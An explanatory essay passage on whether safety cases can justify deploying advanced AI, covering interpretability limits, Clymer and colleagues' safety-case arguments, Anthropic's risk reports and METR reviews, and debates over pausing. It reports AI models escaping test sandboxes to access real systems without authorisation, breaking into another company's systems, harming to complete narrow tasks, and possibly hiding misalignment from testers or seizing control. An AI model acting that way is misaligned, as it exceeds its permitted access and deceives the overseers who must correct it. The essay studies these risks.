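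Nanda calls his forecast uncertain, particularly because he can't predict what huge numbers of AIs working on interpretability might discover. But according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that researchers can check on today's models. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of tests, where simply adjusting the activations worked better than more complicated methods.

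### From the laboratory to a real opportunity

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that always appears just before an AI betrays its users in a staged test. To rely on it, they need to know that the same pattern would appear when a real betrayal could succeed, by which time the AI might be far more capable. Knowing this would require what the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls "an untested theory of how minds change".

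Researchers could reduce this problem by studying the stronger AI itself while they can still contain it, and fitting new probes to it. But they still wouldn't be studying it in the situation where its failures would be fatal. Carlsmith points out that a very capable AI might also think in concepts people can't follow, in which case researchers couldn't give its features meaningful names.

Better tools might help researchers simulate a real opportunity for an AI to take over. Carlsmith suggests that if they could edit the AI's beliefs directly, they could make it hallucinate such an opportunity and see what it did, without having to build a convincing fake world around it. A cruder method is to add random noise to the AI's internal numbers, which might disrupt its efforts to hide something. He doesn't think researchers can count on either method. They would again need a theory of how the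 AI's mind worked to know that the hallucination matched a real opportunity.

### A science of AI motivation

Carlsmith hopes that people can develop such a theory by combining tools for looking inside AIs with very large experiments on their behaviour. Psychologists learn a fair amount about people even though their experiments are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. AI researchers can run the same model through an enormous number of safe situations, change one thing in its training or internals, and run it through them all again. He imagines developers pressing a button after each change to see a summary of how the AI behaves across every safe situation. AIs would have to do most of this work.

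The aim would be to predict how an AI will behave in kinds of situations it has never encountered. Suppose an AI has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. It can always press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers want it to leave the button alone. They can train it not to press the button when it works with fans of some other teams, then test it with fans of teams they left out of training. If it never presses the button in those tests, they have good reason to expect that it won't press it with Dolphins fans either.

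A real chance to take over differs from any safe situation more than safe situations differ from each other, and Carlsmith accepts that studying safe cases may not be enough. He would at least avoid making an AI more capable at the same time as giving it dangerous options. It is easier to predict what someone we know well would do with new power than what they would do if they also took a drug that made them far more intelligent.

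The method also requires an AI that isn't trying to mislead the people studying it, which Carlsmith considers the hardest part of the problem. He expects tools for looking inside the system to help, but fears that moderately good ones would still miss a deceptive AI that could cause a catastrophe.

He is more optimistic about AIs with roughly human abilities. Developers could soon test such an AI far more thoroughly than anyone has ever tested a person, and might then have better reason to trust the AI than to trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. But he adds that people would be safe only if the AI actually turned it down, so doing better than a human isn't the standard that matters in the end.

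## What would a safety case have to show, and what if none can be made?

Tests, theory and tools for looking inside an AI each provide some evidence about its safety, but none is enough alone. Engineers who have to combine partial evidence often do so in a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a reactor's core won't overheat if a cooling pump fails. An argument breaks this into smaller claims, perhaps that a second pump can do the job alone and that no single fault will stop both. Evidence such as trial runs and failure records supports each smaller claim. Then a reviewer independent of the builder looks for gaps. If the reviewer notices that both pumps draw power through the same cable, the argument fails, however well each pump did in its trials.

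British nuclear operators need a safety case before they can start a reactor, and aircraft makers have to satisfy an aviation authority before an airliner carries passengers. This puts the burden of proof on the builder. If the evidence is missing, the nuclear regulator can refuse permission without having to prove that the reactor would melt down. Navaie wants a similar attitude to AI, with researchers examining every claim of safety as though it were false.

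The acceptable risk depends on the possible harm. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a site's risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be at most 1 in 100,000 per year, and would prefer 1 in 10 million. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which adapts safety cases to advanced AI, gives the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe during each period for which regulators approve a system. It says the limit should be much lower for an outcome as bad as humanity losing all its power. If regulators renewed approval every three months, a 0.1% risk per period would add up to about 4% over ten years.

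A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases", so that people would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both a safety case and a risk case. Outside experts would write the risk case against the AI, and regulators would hear both sides, much as a court does.

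### Why weakness stops being an argument

Clymer and colleagues explain the possible arguments for safety by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be a baby who is unable to steal it (inability). He might be in prison (control), or he might be able to take the diamond but be too honest to do so (trustworthiness). The owner might also rely on the word of a security firm (deference).

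An inability argument is the easiest to make. Developers list ways in which an AI could cause a catastrophe, then choose safe tasks that the AI would have to be able to do first. For example, an AI that could earn its own living on the internet should be able to open an account on a website that pays for small online jobs. If it can't do this even after training on human demonstrations, it is probably too weak for the larger plan. The argument is stronger if the AI also fails much easier versions of the task, because people may later find ways to get better performance from the AI.

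Clymer and colleagues think such tests can give strong evidence without new research, but only for fairly weak systems. They expect any AI that could do half of a large economy's intellectual work, by value, to have some of the dangerous abilities. In 2024 they wrote that AI seemed "utterly incapable" of actions such as escaping to an unmonitored server. Two years later, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into another company's systems.

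A safety case cannot argue that a superintelligence is unable to cause a disaster, because under lethal conditions it is able to by definition. Arguments that safeguards would stop it may hold a little longer, but they depend on human testers anticipating whatever escape the AI might find. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that both kinds of argument will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. A safety case would then have to show that the AI won't cause a disaster even though it could.

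Clymer and colleagues suggest making this more manageable by arranging AIs so that a catastrophe would require several of them to misbehave together. Developers could then look for reasons why the AIs might all fail at once, such as similar training or a shared plan to wait for a good opportunity. By ruling out the other causes, developers could reduce the problem to whether the AIs are only pretending to be aligned. That is easier than checking every situation the AIs might meet. But Clymer and colleagues say the method works only if conditions in use don't differ too much from those in testing, so it can't be applied directly to a strongly superhuman AI.

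Another approach is to find out what the AI believes about the effects of its actions. This could work for AIs of any ability, provided people could control them during the investigation. But as of 2024, nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs. A deference argument relies on another AI's judgement that the system is safe, and people would first need good reason to trust that AI. None of the 16 arguments that Clymer and colleagues rate is at once strong, ready to use and suitable for very powerful AI.

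People have had much more practice making the arguments that will eventually stop holding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an influential 2024 framework by Mikita Balesni and colleagues that assumes the AI is misaligned. This is cautious for today's systems, but it leaves out an argument from alignment, which a safety case for a superintelligence would need. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for firmer foundations, with developers considering a system's safety throughout its life, not just at release.

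### A case for a superintelligence

Suppose a company wants to run a superintelligence for a year and claims that the chance of it killing or disempowering humanity is below 1 in 10,000. It admits that the AI could do either if it tried. Its safety case might then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|
| 1. The AI that people will run is the one they examined | Security checks and records of its training |
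| 2. It behaved well in every safe test | Results from many varied tests, including false opportunities to take over |
| 3. It behaved well because of its aims, and not to mislead its testers | Interpretability and experiments on its training |
| 4. It will still behave well when it could really take over | None from any system in that position |
| 5. The behaviour it has learned is good enough to keep people safe | Human judgement, perhaps with help from AI |

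The third and fifth claims would be very hard to establish, but only the fourth has no existing evidence to support it. Nobody has observed an AI decide whether to take over the world when it was able to. The company would need a theory that predicts the AI's choice from observations in safer conditions, and it could not fully check that theory in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's debate-based safety argument avoids this step because it covers only work where single mistakes aren't disastrous.

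Good evidence for the other claims can't make up for doubt about the fourth. If there is a 10% chance that the fourth claim is false, and the AI would cause a disaster in half of those cases, the risk is at least 5%. That is 500 times the company's limit, even if every other claim is certain.

The company might try to reach superintelligence in small steps, using each trusted AI to judge whether a slightly stronger one can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues hope that something like this could extend their arguments to very powerful systems. The steps would have to be extremely reliable, though, because ten steps that are each 99% likely to succeed have only about a 90% chance of all succeeding. One of these AIs would also be the first that could take over, which would be a crucial difference from its predecessors even if it were only slightly more capable.

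The lack of a safety case doesn't mean the AI would kill anyone. A reactor whose test records had burned might also be safe, but its operator still wouldn't be allowed to switch it on.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's risk assessments are among the closest things to a safety case that an AI company has published. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether misaligned actions by the company's models could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) described the assessment as practice for stronger models, since its own rules did not yet require one for Claude Opus 4.

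Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The company argued that it had no particular reason to expect dangerous goals in this model, that its audit had found none, and that the model wasn't capable enough to have fooled the audit. It also considered eight ways the model could contribute to a disaster, including sabotaging safety research and tampering with the training of later models. Anthropic conceded that the danger would be "highly plausible" if companies gave AIs the work of senior technical staff with very little supervision.

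METR (2026) reviewed that assessment and agreed with its conclusion, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of public use are reasonable evidence about a model that can't kill everyone, but nobody could use such evidence to approve a superintelligence. The Nimrod also shows how a long safe record can discourage people from looking for faults.

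The record also included incidents that nobody had known about. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January case happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use, but METR and Anthropic had both assessed the model without knowing about it.

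Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to faults in the models, which reasoned their way towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models, so in August it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 kept the higher estimate in September.

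The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a formal safety case more closely, with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let them misbehave unnoticed. This is an inability argument. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

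Anthropic also says that the models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as AI grows. It admits that misalignment that appears only in particular situations, rather than in many, may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. thezvi points out that those could be situations where the AI has a lot to gain from misbehaving. This possibility is the gap in the fourth claim of the imagined case. Anthropic limits its conclusions to present models, so it doesn't claim to have filled that gap.

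These assessments have had some outside review, but no regulator had to approve them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. The company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a later review of another part of the assessment. Independent checking seems rare in alignment research generally. In a small pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its main claim.

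Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for these assessments, is voluntary and aims to make the benefits of the company's models exceed their harms. In February Anthropic judged that its work met this aim, partly because staying in business lets it do other useful things, such as informing the world about AI. It also estimated what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A nuclear operator can't make up for a gap in its safety case by setting a good example to other operators.

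### Knowing when to refuse

Yudkowsky thinks a competent engineer would stop if no safety case could be made. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he says the "zeroth skill" of a wise engineer is recognising projects that are far beyond present understanding and would do great harm if they failed. For example, a nuclear engineer asked for a reactor that used only plain water to absorb neutrons would refuse, because adding and removing water is a slow and unreliable way to control a reactor.

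Yudkowsky's main example is a contagious virus that would stop people ageing. Serious people at NASA in the 1970s could not have come close to making one, however carefully they worked, because they had no workable design. If they had applied their methods honestly, they would mostly have learned that the virus wasn't safe and that they shouldn't release it. Yudkowsky adds that good engineers would know this before killing a hundred monkeys or a dozen volunteers.

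The virus is a good comparison because it would spread to people who had never agreed to take it, and nobody could recall it. But biologists can work on ageing without releasing such a virus, by testing non-spreading treatments on a few volunteers at a time. AI developers have a similar option if they keep to systems too weak or too specialised to take over. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason not to build superintelligence with present knowledge, but it doesn't rule out all work on AI.

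Yudkowsky thinks the people who run AI companies hold those jobs because they don't see this. A company that did see it would gain little by stopping alone if its rivals carried on, so he and Soares want governments to stop everyone. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a pause would be better than nothing, but he didn't sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies.

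In their 2025 book, he and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international inspection. They also want to ban research into more efficient ways of training AI, because otherwise the limit would have to keep falling. If the computing power needed to train the same AI fell by two-thirds each year, after six years it would be less than a seven-hundredth of what it was. A halt might therefore become harder to enforce the longer it lasted, and a government that cheated would work in secret, with fewer people to notice its mistakes.

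Irving is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that researchers can solve the problem, but he also wants to pause AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure isn't meant to be precise and reflects several basic, unsettled disagreements. He doesn't expect people to settle them until it is too late to change course, and he thinks people's actions in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

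An estimate of extinction risk based on unsettled disputes depends heavily on how many of them must turn out badly to cause extinction. Suppose people give each of three independent questions a 50% chance of having the bad answer. If extinction requires all three bad answers, the estimated risk is 12.5%, but if any one is enough, it is 87.5%. This uncertainty does little to weaken the case for a pause, since even the lower figure is 1,250 times the limit in the imagined safety case.

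### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against demanding this kind of proof in *Searching for Safety* (1988). People learn what is harmful largely by trying things, he wrote, so a rule that lets them try something only after they know it is harmless would stop them from trying anything new. He called this rule "trial without error" and thought it would make people less safe, because they would keep the dangers they already had and lose discoveries that might have reduced them.

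Wildavsky pointed out that the same activity can be both dangerous and protective. Exercise slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during the workout, but regular exercise lowers it overall. A regulator who looked only at the first effect would ban an activity that makes people safer. Wildavsky also doubted that people could foresee most dangers well enough to prevent them one by one, and he preferred to build up general resources, such as knowledge and wealth, that would help people recover from whatever went wrong.

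A serious objection to stopping all AI research is that researchers could still study existing models but wouldn't see the problems that first appear in slightly stronger ones. People learned about evaluation awareness, hidden objectives and the behaviour of large groups of agents by running AIs that sometimes misbehaved. AI might also help people prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.

Critics such as the political theorist Robert Goodin had argued that trial and error is suitable only when errors are sure to be small. Wildavsky answered that people keep their errors small by making many small trials in different ways. That works for weaker AI, where people survive a failed trial and can learn from it, but a critical try can't be made small in this way. His argument therefore supports experiments up to the point where AI could take over, but not the step past it.

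### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure the diseases that kill many of them, so delaying it could mean more deaths. In 2003 Bostrom argued that this kind of delay matters little compared with the risk of extinction. He calculated that if all the people who might ever live count equally, lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

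In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he counts only people who are already alive. He compares launching a superintelligence to having a risky operation for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it would then increase their expected lifespan if the chance of extinction was below about 97%.

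That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait and launch when it is safer. Here is a simple way to compare the two. Let p₁ be the chance of extinction if people launch now, p₂ the chance if they wait a year, and d the share of people who die during that year. If a successful launch would save everyone still alive, waiting saves more of today's people when:

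(1 − d)(1 − p₂) > 1 − p₁

With eight billion people alive, d is about 0.75%.

| Risk of extinction if people launch now | Waiting a year saves more lives if the risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | no figure is low enough |

At Irving's estimate of 50%, a year's wait would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only half a percentage point. The formula favors launching, because it assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once and gives no weight to future generations. But even under the formula, waiting is worthwhile only if people use the extra year to make AI safer. Otherwise, people would die during that year without any benefit to the rest.

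In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where people could launch a superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully. He expects people to learn most about safety once they have the real system to study, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Yudkowsky would object that such a system may already be able to take over. Bostrom's plan works only if people can recognise when a system is about to become that capable and stop before it does.

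### Acting without proof

People have to choose without certainty, because waiting is also a choice with unknown results. Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning to justify building AI despite its doubts about safety. Irving starts from the same fact but concludes that people should pause, because they would have to act before the main disputes were settled.

Nobody could produce a complete safety case for a halt either, because halting might lead to conflict between countries or give some government dangerous surveillance powers. But governments could usually lift a halt that was doing harm, whereas nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before a launch than before a halt.

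A rule based on safety cases could keep much of the learning that Wildavsky wanted. Regulators would let developers build and test stronger AIs as long as the developers could show, with a wide margin, that those AIs were unable to cause a catastrophe. Once they could no longer show this, developers would have to stop until they could support the claim that an AI would behave well even if it had a real chance to take over.

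Such a rule would depend on people noticing when they reached the limit and keeping to it. thezvi expects companies to change their thresholds if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, and Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But after studying the company's private data, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.
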